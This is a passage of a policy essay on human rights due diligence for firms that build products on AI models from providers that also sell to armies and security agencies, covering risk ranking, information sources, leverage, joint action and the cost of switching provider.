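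OHCHR's report on AI, published on 18 June 2026, is mainly about states. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, an article for the University of Valladolid, the report treats due diligence as a legal duty that governments have once they know, or ought to know, of a risk. If a government cannot assess or reduce the risks of a military, policing or border system, it may have to do without it. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* also lists recommendations that states regulate both developers and deployers, keep public registers of the AI that public bodies use, and publish impact assessments. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, includes a call to remove excessive trade-secret claims that keep people from getting justice.

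None of these three summaries mentions a duty on businesses to look into their supplier's other customers. If governments followed the recommendations, Firm A could still look up police and border systems in a public register, though the register would probably not include classified systems.

### Which harms come first?

Under the UNGPs, Firm A should start with the most severe harm it may be involved in. The OECD also considers likelihood. If a system carries an unlikely but very severe risk and a likely but milder one, the OECD expects its developers to monitor both and respond to whichever they judge more significant at the time.

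What Firm A should do about the army depends more on its own involvement in the harm than on how likely the harm is. An unlawful attack using a provider's model may not be a remote possibility, since the US military has already used Claude to help identify targets, according to news reports. But ranking applies only to harms that a firm causes, contributes to or is directly linked to, and on the better reading of the UNGPs, Firm A would have none of these connections to the army's attack.

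The broad reading would put the attack at the top of Firm A's list, but the firm would still not have to spend most of its time on it. The OECD expects effort in proportion to a firm's size, place in the supply chain, leverage and involvement, as well as the severity of the harm. Firm A could read two or three reports on its provider, send a letter, and go back to testing its assistant.

The table applies this to four harms.

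| Harm | Severity | Firm A's involvement | What Firm A can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency gets shoppers' messages from the provider and uses them to persecute someone | Grave, and hard to undo | Direct link; possible contribution if Firm A sends more data than it needs to | Remove names and addresses before messages leave its system |
| The assistant shows one shopper's details to another | Usually moderate, but grave for someone hiding from a violent partner | Cause or contribution | Test for leaks and limit which records the assistant can open |
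| The assistant gives a dangerous answer to a person in distress | Possibly fatal | Cause or contribution | Test such messages and pass them to a member of staff |
| An army uses the provider's model in an unlawful attack | The gravest | Probably none | Record what is public and ask the provider about its limits |

Firm A should start with the data it sends to its provider. An abusive agency is much less likely to obtain a shopper's message than the assistant is to leak one, but the harm could be grave, and Firm A would be directly linked to it on either reading. Firm A can also reduce this risk without anyone's permission by removing personal details from messages, which makes leaks less damaging too.

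Firm B has to compare the risks of its AI systems with those of everything else it does. The OECD lets a Group 3 firm prioritize other issues if its AI carries no significant risks. For a retailer, abuses in the factories that make its goods may well take priority over the risks of a shopping assistant.

Neither firm can leave these problems to its provider. The working group cites Spain's national football league, which was fined over an alleged failure to assess data protection risks before it installed biometric identification in stadiums. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data. In 2022, Denmark's data protection authority suspended the use of Google's laptops and software in Helsingør's primary schools because the municipality had not dealt with the risk that personal data would pass to Google.

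### Where to look, and what stays hidden

The simplest source is the provider. If the provider does not answer, the OECD suggests that the firm keep asking and meanwhile consult assessments by industry groups, academic studies, safety ratings and reports from campaign groups. The OECD also points firms to court cases, its AI Incidents Monitor and its database of complaints to National Contact Points.

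| Source | What a deployer can learn | What it probably cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and data terms | Whether the provider trains on users' messages, and how long it keeps them | Whether an agency has secretly obtained them |
| Usage policy | Limits on ordinary buyers, and sometimes on governments | Special terms for an army |
| Transparency report | How many requests for user data the provider received from governments | Whose data they wanted |
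| Contract databases | The buyer, seller, date and value of many public contracts | Classified work, and sales through another company |
| Freedom-of-information releases | The wording of contracts | Whatever the government blacks out |
| Court files | Evidence about how a system works and who controls it | Sealed evidence, and anything nobody has sued over |
| Securities filings | Revenue, lawsuits and risks to the company | How a particular agency uses the model |
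| News reports and trackers | Reported uses and partnerships | Often, whether the report is true |

Freedom-of-information releases and court files have been the most revealing sources so far. Firm A does not need a lawyer to use them, because much of what came out of The Intercept's and Anthropic's lawsuits is public.

Securities filings are less useful because companies write them for investors. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract could be worth at most about 1.2% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, and a company may say little about a contract of that size even if the work is dangerous.

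The US government publishes its spending on USAspending, and the EU publishes larger public tenders on Tenders Electronic Daily. A deployer should search either database for the model's provider and for contractors that build the model into their products.

The law also limits what transparency reports can disclose. American companies may publish the number of national security requests they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so a provider that reported the lowest range might have received none or several hundred. According to the working group, law enforcement and migration authorities in the EU won an exemption from publishing details of their high-risk AI systems in a public database.

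Even the provider cannot get some information, as was the case for Anthropic once the Pentagon had installed Claude. Firm A should not spend an afternoon trying to find out whether the model played a part in a particular attack. It should record the answer as "unknown", because a search that finds no military use does not show that there was none.

A deployer may be able to find out slightly more about confidential work than about classified work. The OECD accepts trade secrets and security as reasons to withhold information, but still expects companies to make a good-faith effort to communicate. It suggests sharing details under a non-disclosure agreement, or with an industry body that the company's buyers trust. A provider might do this for Firm B, but probably not for a firm that pays $20,000 a year.

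A small deployer can also save work by relying on what the OECD calls "control points", the few companies in a supply chain that deal with many others. The OECD says that developers of foundation models may qualify. If a control point does its own due diligence properly, its buyers get some assurance without investigating every other company in the chain. This is a sensible approach for a small firm, but it gives the least assurance where the provider's model runs on classified networks.

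### A one-day check for Firm A

Neither the working group nor the OECD says how long a check should take. For a firm with 12 staff and one AI product, one working day would cover the main points.

1. **List the parties (30 minutes).** Write down which model the assistant uses, which company developed it, whether a reseller stands in between, and who buys the assistant.
2. **Follow the data (two hours).** Read the provider's and reseller's data terms. Find out whether either company trains on shoppers' messages, how long it keeps them, and whether it promises to tell Firm A about government requests. Turn off training if possible, and stop sending personal details that the assistant does not need.
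3. **Test the assistant (two and a half hours).** Try to make it reveal another shopper's order. Send it messages from an angry shopper, a child and someone who mentions suicide. Check that it tells people they are talking to a machine and that they can reach a human.
4. **Look up the provider (one hour).** Read its usage policy and any statement on government work, then search recent news and one independent assessment. Save the pages, because policies change.
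5. **Look at Firm A's own buyers (30 minutes).** Flag any police force, border agency, defence contractor or reseller that might supply one, and make further checks before the next sale to it.
6. **Write it down (90 minutes).** Record the findings, the unknowns and one person responsible for each problem. Email the provider, and set a date to repeat the check.

Firm A could send a short email asking whether the provider trains on its shoppers' messages, whether it would tell Firm A if an agency asked for them, which limits on surveillance and weapons apply to its government buyers, and who approves sales to armed forces. The provider may reply with only a link to a help page. Firm A should save the reply anyway, with the date, as a record that it asked.

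Firm A should repeat the check once a year, and sooner if it changes model, sells to a public agency or reads credible reports that its provider has shared users' data. It could save time by sharing findings with other firms. The working group points out that many businesses buy AI from the same developers, so firms can warn each other about problems they find. The OECD also encourages large companies to help smaller business partners with due diligence, so a retail chain that buys Firm A's assistant could share its research on the provider.

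Firm A could also use AI to search the news, as the OECD suggests. An employee should open every source it relies on, because the working group warns that a business cannot hand over its responsibilities to a machine. If the tool runs on the provider's own model, staff have another reason to check its answers about the provider.

One page on Firm A's website would be enough, because the working group accepts alternatives to a formal report as long as the information is clear, accurate and easy to find. The page should name the model's developer and any reseller, explain what happens to shoppers' messages, and tell people how to complain or reach a human. If the provider also sells to armed forces, Firm A could add that, with the date it checked. The UNGPs probably do not require this, but it would let the shops that buy the assistant decide for themselves.

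### A fuller check for Firm B

Firm B has a legal department and buys far more software, so its check should take a team several weeks. The team should include people from procurement, data protection and human rights, as well as workers' representatives if the firm uses AI to manage staff. A senior manager should be responsible for the results, and the board should see them.

The team would first list every AI system in the company, including those inside products it bought for other reasons, such as email or recruitment software. H&M Group, another retailer, puts all its AI projects through a checklist and reviews each product regularly after launch, according to a submission that the working group cites. Firm B could use a similar checklist to decide which systems need a closer look.

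For its main provider, Firm B should send the questions that the OECD sets out for users of high-risk systems:

- Which standards on responsible AI has the provider committed to?
- What serious harms or risks has it identified?
- How does it decide which to address first?
- What has it done about them, and by when will it do the rest?
- How does it measure the results?
- How does it help to repair harm?

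These questions are not specific to military customers, so Firm B should add some that are. It could ask how the provider decides whether a government sale is high-risk, who can refuse one, whether the provider's published limits appear in the contract, and whether the provider can detect a breach. Firm B could offer to sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for fuller answers. It might learn something it cannot publish, so the agreement should at least let it say that it received a briefing and whether its concerns remain.

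The team should compare the answers with public records, including contract databases, court files and securities filings. It should also examine any shares Firm B holds in the provider and any tools the two have built together. If the team cannot speak to people in a war zone or under surveillance, the OECD accepts human rights defenders, trade unions and other independent experts as a reasonable alternative.

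Firm B has the best chance of getting information just before it signs or renews a contract. The working group recommends that businesses write human rights requirements into their tenders and ask for documents that explain how a system works. Firm B could also ask the provider to agree to give notice of changes to its data terms or its policy on military use. EU law entitles some buyers to certain documents even without such terms. If the provider refuses the extra terms, Firm B should record the refusal.

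Firm B should publish its findings in its annual sustainability report. The OECD's list of what to publish includes a company's policies, the serious risks it has found, how it ranked them, what it has done about them and how it tracks the results. For AI, Firm B should name its main providers, explain why it ranked their military work where it did, and list the questions they did not answer. It may leave out trade secrets.

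Firm B needs to word its claims carefully. It can use a letter to support the statement "Our provider told us that it does not share our shoppers' messages with security agencies," but it probably cannot know that the messages never reach those agencies.

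## What leverage does a small deployer have?

If Firm A asks its provider about military sales and gets only a link to a help page, it can stop there or press harder. Whether pressing would achieve anything depends on the firm's leverage, meaning its ability to change what others do.

### What Guiding Principle 19 requires

A firm that has contributed to a harm should use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm "to the greatest extent possible", according to the OECD wording reproduced in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 19*. A firm that is only directly linked to the harm should consider its leverage, how much it depends on the relationship, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people, according to the United Nations commentary on Principle 19. If its leverage is too weak, it can offer the other party incentives and join with other firms.

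For Firms A and B, this duty probably covers an agency's misuse of their shoppers' messages but not an army's attacks, though they may choose to press their provider about both.

To change what an army does, Firm A must persuade its provider, and the provider must then persuade the army. The second step can fail even if the first succeeds. When Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. To protect shoppers' messages, Firm A only needs to change what its provider does, or stop sending them to the provider.

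The United Nations' 2012 guide to corporate responsibility lists several sources of leverage, including control over the other party, the terms of the contract, the firm's share of the other party's business, the value of the firm's good opinion, and the ability to involve other companies or a government. Firm A has no control over its provider, and its share of the provider's business is easy to calculate.

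### Firm A's share of the revenue

Anthropic took in $16.956 billion between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The table compares this with what various buyers would pay in three months.

| Buyer | Payment in three months | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, at $20,000 a year | $5,000 | 0.00003% |
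| 100,000 firms like Firm A | $500 million | 2.9% |
| Firm B, if it paid $10 million a year | $2.5 million | 0.015% |
| The Pentagon, if it paid its full $200 million ceiling in one year | $50 million | 0.3% |
| One of Anthropic's five largest buyers, on average | About $710 million | 4.2% |

The last row relies on *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, which reports that buyers outside the top five supplied 79% of the quarter's revenue. On average, each of the top five therefore pays as much as about 140,000 firms like Firm A.

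Firm A's share of Anthropic's revenue is also shrinking. It would have paid one dollar in every 950,000 that Anthropic received in the first quarter, and one in every 3.4 million in the third. Even if 100,000 such firms left together, the lost revenue would be less than a tenth of what Anthropic added between the second and third quarters.

It would also be hard to find 100,000 such firms. Sacra reports that about 40 million buyers each spend less than $100,000 a year and together supply 26% of Anthropic's revenue. That is roughly $230 each, so most are probably individual subscribers. Firm A spends far more than the typical small buyer, but losing it would barely affect Anthropic's revenue.

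A few large buyers have much more leverage. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two unnamed buyers each supplied 12%, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors have guessed that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that let their users choose between Claude and competing models. If so, Anthropic's most powerful buyers in 2025 were deployers, and each could have moved much of its spending to other providers.

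Businesses already move their spending between AI providers for commercial reasons. Many of Anthropic's buyers pay by usage without a long commitment, while Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, almost all of it on computing. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Neither example concerns human rights, but both show that a provider has reason to care when many deployers can leave easily.

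A customer's power over a provider also depends on more than the revenue it brings. The Pentagon's contract was worth very little to Anthropic compared with its commercial sales, yet the Pentagon could threaten those sales by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Firm A has no comparable power, so it would have to rely on persuasion, publicity or other firms.

### Whose conduct does the contract control?

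Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish standard terms for business buyers. Firm A accepts them when it opens an account and has little chance of changing them. Under all three, the buyer promises to follow the provider's usage rules, and the provider may suspend a buyer that breaks them. The provider makes promises about its service and the buyer's data, but it does not promise to consult Firm A about sales to others or tell Firm A about them.

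The provider also decides how strictly to enforce its rules. According to Fried, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from buyers who were breaking its policies or terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than the total that 100,000 firms like Firm A would have paid in the same period. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions to train its own model on the answers. A provider may therefore lose money by enforcing its rules, and Firm A has no contractual right to make it enforce them.

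Standard terms can still change when many buyers want the same thing. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models by default on data that businesses sent through its API, and presented this as a response to their feedback. The change made Firm A's data less likely to end up in a military tool through model training. It is one of the clearest examples of deployers influencing a provider's terms, but it concerned only the buyers' own data, and OpenAI did not have to give up another contract to make it.

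In 2021 a working group of the American Bar Association published model clauses for international supply chains that divide human rights duties more evenly between buyer and supplier. Both must carry out due diligence, and the buyer must also avoid purchasing practices that make abuse more likely, such as impossible deadlines. The working group had factories in mind, where the harm occurs in making the goods that the buyer ordered.

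An AI contract would need extra wording to cover the provider's other sales. Firm B could propose that the provider assess the human rights risks of every sale to an army, police force or border agency, and report the main findings to Firm B in confidence. In return, Firm B would promise to assess its own uses of the model and cooperate if either company found a harm. The provider might well refuse, since the findings could be classified or belong to its government client. Firm B would be more likely to get a commitment about its own shoppers' data.

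### Who else could press the provider?

Shift's *Using Leverage in Business Relationships to Reduce Human Rights Risks* describes several kinds of leverage besides buying power, including joint action with business partners and with groups outside business. It also advises companies to look for the moments when they have the most influence, such as when they negotiate or renew a contract.

Firm A pays by usage, so it may never have a renewal. Firm B is more likely to commit money in advance. Some buyers do this, since Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted but unrecognised revenue at the end of September, according to Sacra. At $10 million a year, Firm B would be among Anthropic's 250 or so largest buyers and could reasonably expect to meet someone with the authority to answer its questions.

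Resellers have even more influence. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fried. A deployer that buys through one of them can put its questions to the reseller as well as to Anthropic. But all three have Pentagon agreements, so they have little reason to press Anthropic to refuse such work. They would have more reason to protect data that passes through their own systems.

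Other companies between the provider and its users may be easier to approach. Sacra describes a multi-year, $200 million partnership between Anthropic and Snowflake, a data company that sells Claude along with its own products. That equals the ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract. The accounting firms Deloitte and PwC also use Claude, and PwC includes it in client work. If Firm B already hires one of these firms, it could ask how that firm checked the provider, although accounting firms have government clients of their own.

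Public bodies could also put pressure on providers. Under Principle 6 of the UNGPs, states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they buy from. The UN Human Rights Council's working group points to model EU clauses for public buyers of AI, and to standard Chilean tender terms with ethical requirements. If a city wanted to use Firm A's assistant, it could ask how the model's provider handles residents' data and requests from security agencies. Firm A could then put the same questions to the provider with the added weight of a public contract. Few governments would be likely to use procurement to discourage sales to their own armies.

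### The backlash against OpenAI

OpenAI's Pentagon deal in early 2026 shows how quickly a provider can respond to public pressure. OpenAI announced the classified-network agreement on Saturday 28 February. Social media users urged each other to cancel their subscriptions in a "delete ChatGPT" campaign, according to a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*.

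Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use, estimated the effects. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% that Saturday compared with the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%, and the number of Americans using the app that day fell by 13%. US downloads of Claude rose by 51%, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

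The lasting loss was probably much smaller than these figures suggest. We can't calculate how many people deleted the app from the 295% increase, because Lee does not give the number of uninstalls on a normal day. By Sunday, US daily use was only 2% lower than a week earlier, and worldwide daily use rose by 3% on Monday. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

Nevertheless, OpenAI changed course by Monday night. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had approached the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework the contract, and told employees that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports three changes:

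- The Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".
- The ban extends to personal information that the government buys, such as location records from data brokers. The earlier wording covered only private information.
- Intelligence agencies such as the NSA may not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

OpenAI and the Department of War had not yet signed the new wording when Axios saw it. OpenAI confirmed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had added language on surveillance to the agreement, and described the addition as clarifying existing principles. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about how AI might enable legal surveillance.

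The backlash very probably caused the change, or at least hastened it. The timing fits, Axios describes the new wording as a response to the criticism, and Altman acknowledged that the announcement had gone badly. But Altman also said he already shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance, so he may have wanted firmer terms anyway. The Pentagon agreed to the wording, and an official told Axios that this showed its dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance.

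The change mostly benefited people like those who had complained. In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" are mainly citizens and permanent residents, so the wording would leave out most foreigners, including many who live in the United States. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" may also allow the Pentagon to collect Americans' information incidentally while watching someone else. None of the three changes restricts how the Pentagon may use the models to choose targets. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's "muddled messaging" had raised further doubts about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

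We cannot credit deployers with the result. Sensor Tower measured people who use a phone app, not firms that pay for the API. Axios mentions critics and the thousands of questions that Altman tried to answer on X, but no firm that builds on OpenAI's models. Some business buyers may have complained privately, but we do not know how many, what they asked for, or whether it made a difference.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

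Microsoft went further than OpenAI when it withdrew services that Unit 8200 was already using to store intercepted Palestinian calls. In May 2025 the company had said it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on the unit's use of Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff about the withdrawal.

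Journalists provided the evidence that the earlier review had missed, and Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. Campaigners and a group of Microsoft employees had been demanding for months that the company end its work for the Israeli military. Some of the employees occupied Smith's office in August, and Microsoft dismissed several protesters. The published accounts describe no role for firms that rent Microsoft's cloud for ordinary work.

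Microsoft kept other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft had ended its own involvement in the unit's surveillance, but Palestinians may have been no safer from it.

Microsoft could act because the unit had stored its data on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft's terms already covered what the unit was doing. Anthropic had no such control over the models that the Pentagon installed on its own networks. So a deployer should ask whether the provider's rules for ordinary buyers also apply to armies, and whether the provider can switch off the service. If both are true, outsiders with good evidence of abuse have a realistic chance of getting the provider to act.

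### Shareholder pressure

Shareholders can formally raise these questions by putting proposals to a vote. In 2025 more than 60 Microsoft shareholders asked the company to report on how well its human rights checks detect misuse by its customers. They held about $80 million of its shares, roughly 0.002% of the company. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed at the annual meeting in December, more than two months after Microsoft withdrew the services from Unit 8200.

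The vote therefore did not cause the withdrawal. The proposal may have added to the pressure on Microsoft, since the shareholders had filed it before the Guardian's report, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of the reporting and the staff protests.

Shareholders in some other providers have even less power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned stock-market listing, describes a special share that gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could defeat any ordinary proposal even if every other shareholder supported it. Some shares carry no votes, and Anthropic says their holders are mainly strategic business partners. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects the majority of the board.

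If Firm B bought Anthropic shares to gain influence, it would get the right to question the company but almost no influence over its decisions. Under the UN's advice, it would also become directly linked, as an investor, to harm from the company's military work. Writing to the trust might be more useful. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Outsiders can appeal to this duty, but they have no right to sue if the board disagrees.

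### Could deployers act together?

The UN working group acknowledges in paragraph 46 of its 2025 report that one business may not be able to make an AI developer improve. It recommends joint action, arguing that a group can "wield greater leverage". It adds that businesses can use their relationships with developers to obtain remedies for people who have suffered harm.

The working group's example is the Business Council for Ethics of AI, which brings UNESCO (the UN's culture and education agency) together with companies that develop or use AI. It also mentions the Responsible Business Alliance, whose more than 250 member businesses share advice on AI ethics. Neither example shows buyers persuading a developer to refuse or limit a government contract. Because the UNESCO council includes developers, buyers may find it useful for talking to them but awkward for organising a campaign against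 one of their contracts.

Businesses will sign joint statements about AI when it suits them. More than 100 technology, finance and other companies signed a call for better cyberdefence in August 2026, according to The Information, although OpenAI led the effort. The enterprise clients that contacted Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon asked how it would affect them.

The best-known test of joint pressure on a technology company was in July 2020, when more than 1,000 companies stopped buying advertisements on Facebook to protest its handling of hate speech. Facebook agreed to label some rule-breaking posts by politicians and to let outsiders audit parts of its work. But it had millions of advertisers, and the 100 largest supplied only 16% of its revenue. Its revenue was 22% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. The boycott did little financial damage, so the companies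 won these changes mainly through bad publicity.

Deployers might have more leverage over an AI provider with a few very large buyers, if those buyers joined in. Small firms would have to organise in much larger numbers. Fifty firms like Firm A would together spend $1 million a year, as much as one of Anthropic's 1,900 or so largest buyers. Five hundred would spend $10 million, as much as Firm B. A trade association or reseller could buy for them as a single large account and ask for contract terms that no member could get alone.

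Competition law limits how deployers can act together. The EU and US both prohibit companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and a joint refusal to buy is riskier than a joint letter. In 2024 Elon Musk's company X sued an advertisers' association and several of its members, accusing them of an illegal boycott. The association closed its responsible-media initiative within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources. A group of small software firms would struggle to afford even the early stages of such a case.

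Firms have more room to share information. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies may generally share a database of suppliers' practices if it does not oblige anyone to buy from or avoid any supplier. The Commission also considers joint purchasing unlikely to cause problems when the group has no more than 15% of each of the markets in which it buys and sells. Five hundred firms like Firm A would be far below that in the market for AI models. They should still avoid discussing the prices they charge their own buyers, and each should decide for itself whether to stay with the provider.

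A joint letter is most likely to succeed if it asks for things the provider can grant without an army's consent. The firms could ask the provider to warn them, where the law allows, about government requests for their users' data, publish the limits that apply to military and surveillance customers, and define terms such as "domestic surveillance". A trade body could send the letter for its members, so Firm A would spend perhaps an hour reading and signing it. If the provider also sells to public bodies, a city or a university could sign too.

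## When should a deployer change provider?

If a provider ignores its buyers' letters, each buyer has to decide whether to keep paying. The UNGPs and the OECD guidelines treat leaving as one possible response to a harm that is directly linked to a firm. For Firms A and B, that harm would probably be an agency's misuse of their shoppers' messages. Leaving over an army's attacks would be voluntary, though the firms can use the same factors to decide.

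### The four factors

The OECD text in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. IV Paragraph 48* lists the same four factors as the UN commentary on Principle 19: the firm's leverage, how crucial the relationship is, how severe the harm is, and whether leaving would itself harm people. Under the OECD text, responsibility does not shift from whoever causes the harm to a firm linked to that harm.

The United Nations considers a provider crucial only if it supplies a product or service that is essential to the business and has no reasonable alternative source. Firm A's assistant cannot run without a model, but several companies sell suitable ones, so no single provider is crucial to it. The OECD, however, counts developers of general-purpose AI among the suppliers that may be "difficult or impossible to disengage from". Firm A could leave one of these developers fairly easily but would struggle to avoid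 all of them.

The United Nations' 2012 guide combines the first two factors:

| | Firm has leverage | Firm lacks leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship is crucial | Use the leverage to reduce the risk | Try to gain leverage. If that fails, consider leaving, or show efforts to reduce the abuse and accept the consequences of staying |
| Relationship is not crucial | Use the leverage. If that fails, take steps to leave | Look for reasonable ways to gain leverage. If none works, consider leaving |

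Firm A belongs in the bottom right-hand box. The more severe the abuse, the sooner a firm should expect to see change before it decides whether to leave its provider.

Leaving can also hurt people, just as workers may lose their wages when a clothing brand drops a factory. If Firm A left its provider, few people would be hurt, although a weaker model might mishandle a message from someone in distress. Firm C faces a harder decision about its client, the border agency. Withdrawing a tool that translates asylum forms could hurt applicants. But if officers were using Firm C's product to find people and return them to danger, staying would probably be worse.

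The OECD regards leaving a provider as a last resort, for when other efforts have failed or cannot work, or when the harm is too severe. It often prefers that a firm stay if the firm can show a realistic prospect of improvement. A firm may also suspend the relationship while it presses for change.

### What a firm that stays has to show

While the abuse continues, a firm that stays should be able to show what it is doing to reduce it. It must also accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of the connection. If a firm cannot leave, the OECD recommends reporting the problem internally, continuing to monitor the provider, and reconsidering when circumstances change. It also suggests explaining the decision publicly.

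Firm A could state in a few sentences on its website that it strips names and addresses from messages, when it asked the provider about government requests, what the provider replied, and when it will check again.

The OECD and OHCHR hold that a firm that ignores a harm directly linked to it may in time become a contributor to that harm.

### Does one firm's departure change anything?

Firm A's fee is so small that losing it would not affect any military contract. Even a supplier's refusal may achieve little. By the time Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, the Israeli military had already moved data off Microsoft's cloud, according to a Guardian report cited by TechYes. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, warns in *Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2* that abuse may worsen if less careful companies replace those that leave. That warning applies to Firm C, which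 a worse seller could replace, but not to Firm A, which has no role in the army's work for another company to take over.

Philosophers have argued for decades about harms to which each person adds almost nothing. One reply to the claim that an individual's choice makes no difference relies on probability. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more chickens, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken ordered.

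Suppose a provider would drop its army contract if 10,000 firms like Firm A left, and that any number of other firms from zero to 20,000 is equally likely to leave. Firm A then has about a one in 20,000 chance of tipping the decision. If another provider would replace most of the lost service, so that ending the contract cut the harm by only a twentieth, Firm A's leaving would reduce the expected harm by about one 400,000th. That still matters if the harm is huge, but the numbers are invented, and the true chance may be far smaller. An AI provider with billions in quarterly revenue has plenty of slack, and Mark Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that real supply chains have so much slack that a single buyer's chance of triggering a change can be close to zero.

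A better practical reason to leave is to send the provider a signal. A provider that loses an account without explanation will probably blame price or quality. If Firm A and other firms give their reasons, the provider learns that its military work is losing it customers. The OECD considers it a form of leverage to tell a partner, privately or publicly, that the firm may leave. OpenAI began reworking its Pentagon contract within days of the 2026 backlash, although it had lost few users, which suggests that reputation can matter more than revenue.

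Others hold that taking part in a wrong is wrong whatever the effect. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a thousand torturers who together cause a thousand victims agony, though each torturer adds only an imperceptible amount to each victim's pain. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), focuses instead on intentions. He holds that the airmen who bombed Dresden share responsibility for the firestorm because each intended to do his part in the raid, even though the city would have burned without him.

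Neither argument applies easily to Firm A. The torturers hurt people directly, whereas Firm A's fees hurt nobody until a provider and an army make further decisions. Firm A is also buying answers to shoppers' questions, with no intention of doing its part in a war. UN advice on taxes supports a similar conclusion. *The Business of Leaving*, by B4Ukraine, a coalition that urges companies to quit Russia, reports OHCHR's view in *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023) that paying taxes to a government does not by itself make a business "involved" in that government's abuses.

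"It makes no difference" is a poor excuse for a firm that is already contributing to a harm, but rejecting that excuse does not oblige Firm A to change provider. Its owners may still decide that they do not want to fund a company that arms a particular government, which is a reasonable choice with a modest cost.

### What would switching cost Firm A?

A rough estimate can assume that a day of staff time costs $600 and that the assistant answers questions and looks up orders.

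| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 500 past questions and grade the new model's answers | 5 days | $3,000 |
| Rewrite the prompts and the connection to order records | 5 days | $3,000 |
| Try the new model on some live traffic and fix its faults | 5 days | $3,000 |
| Review the contract and data terms, and notify the shops | 3 days | $1,800 |
| Pay both providers for one month | | $1,700 |
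| Total | 18 days | $12,500 |

Switching would cost Firm A about as much as it spends on the model in seven and a half months. If the new provider charged 25% more, Firm A would also pay an extra $5,000 a year. If it charged 25% less, the switch would pay for itself in two and a half years. Quality is harder to predict, because instructions that work well with one model may produce worse answers from another. Testing should therefore include dangerous cases, such as a message about suicide, as well as common ones.

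Most firms that build on AI models seem to stay with their provider. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, found in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Many large companies do use several providers, however. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in 2025 that 37% of the 100 technology chiefs it surveyed used five or more models. In an extreme case in 2026, the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems.

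Cloud contracts can tie a firm to a reseller more tightly than to a model. The law firm MBHB, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI may now sell through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as Microsoft's. A firm on one of these clouds can therefore change models more cheaply by keeping the same account, but it would still be paying a company with its own Pentagon agreement. Firm B may also have committed to spending a fixed sum. If it had committed $30 million over three years and left after one, it could owe up to $20 million. The EU's Data Act is due to ban fees for switching cloud services from January 2027, but that would not necessarily cancel such a commitment.

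Firm A can make a later switch easier by keeping its prompts separate from the rest of its software and saving its test questions. It could also send a small share of its traffic to a second provider. Leaving would then take days instead of weeks, and a warning that it might leave would be more credible.

### Where could the firm go?

Moving between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI does not take a firm away from military suppliers, because the contracts reported by The Intercept cover all four. Stricter published limits are also a poor guide to a provider's military involvement. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), Anthropic was the first of the four with clearance for classified systems, though it later refused the Pentagon's terms.

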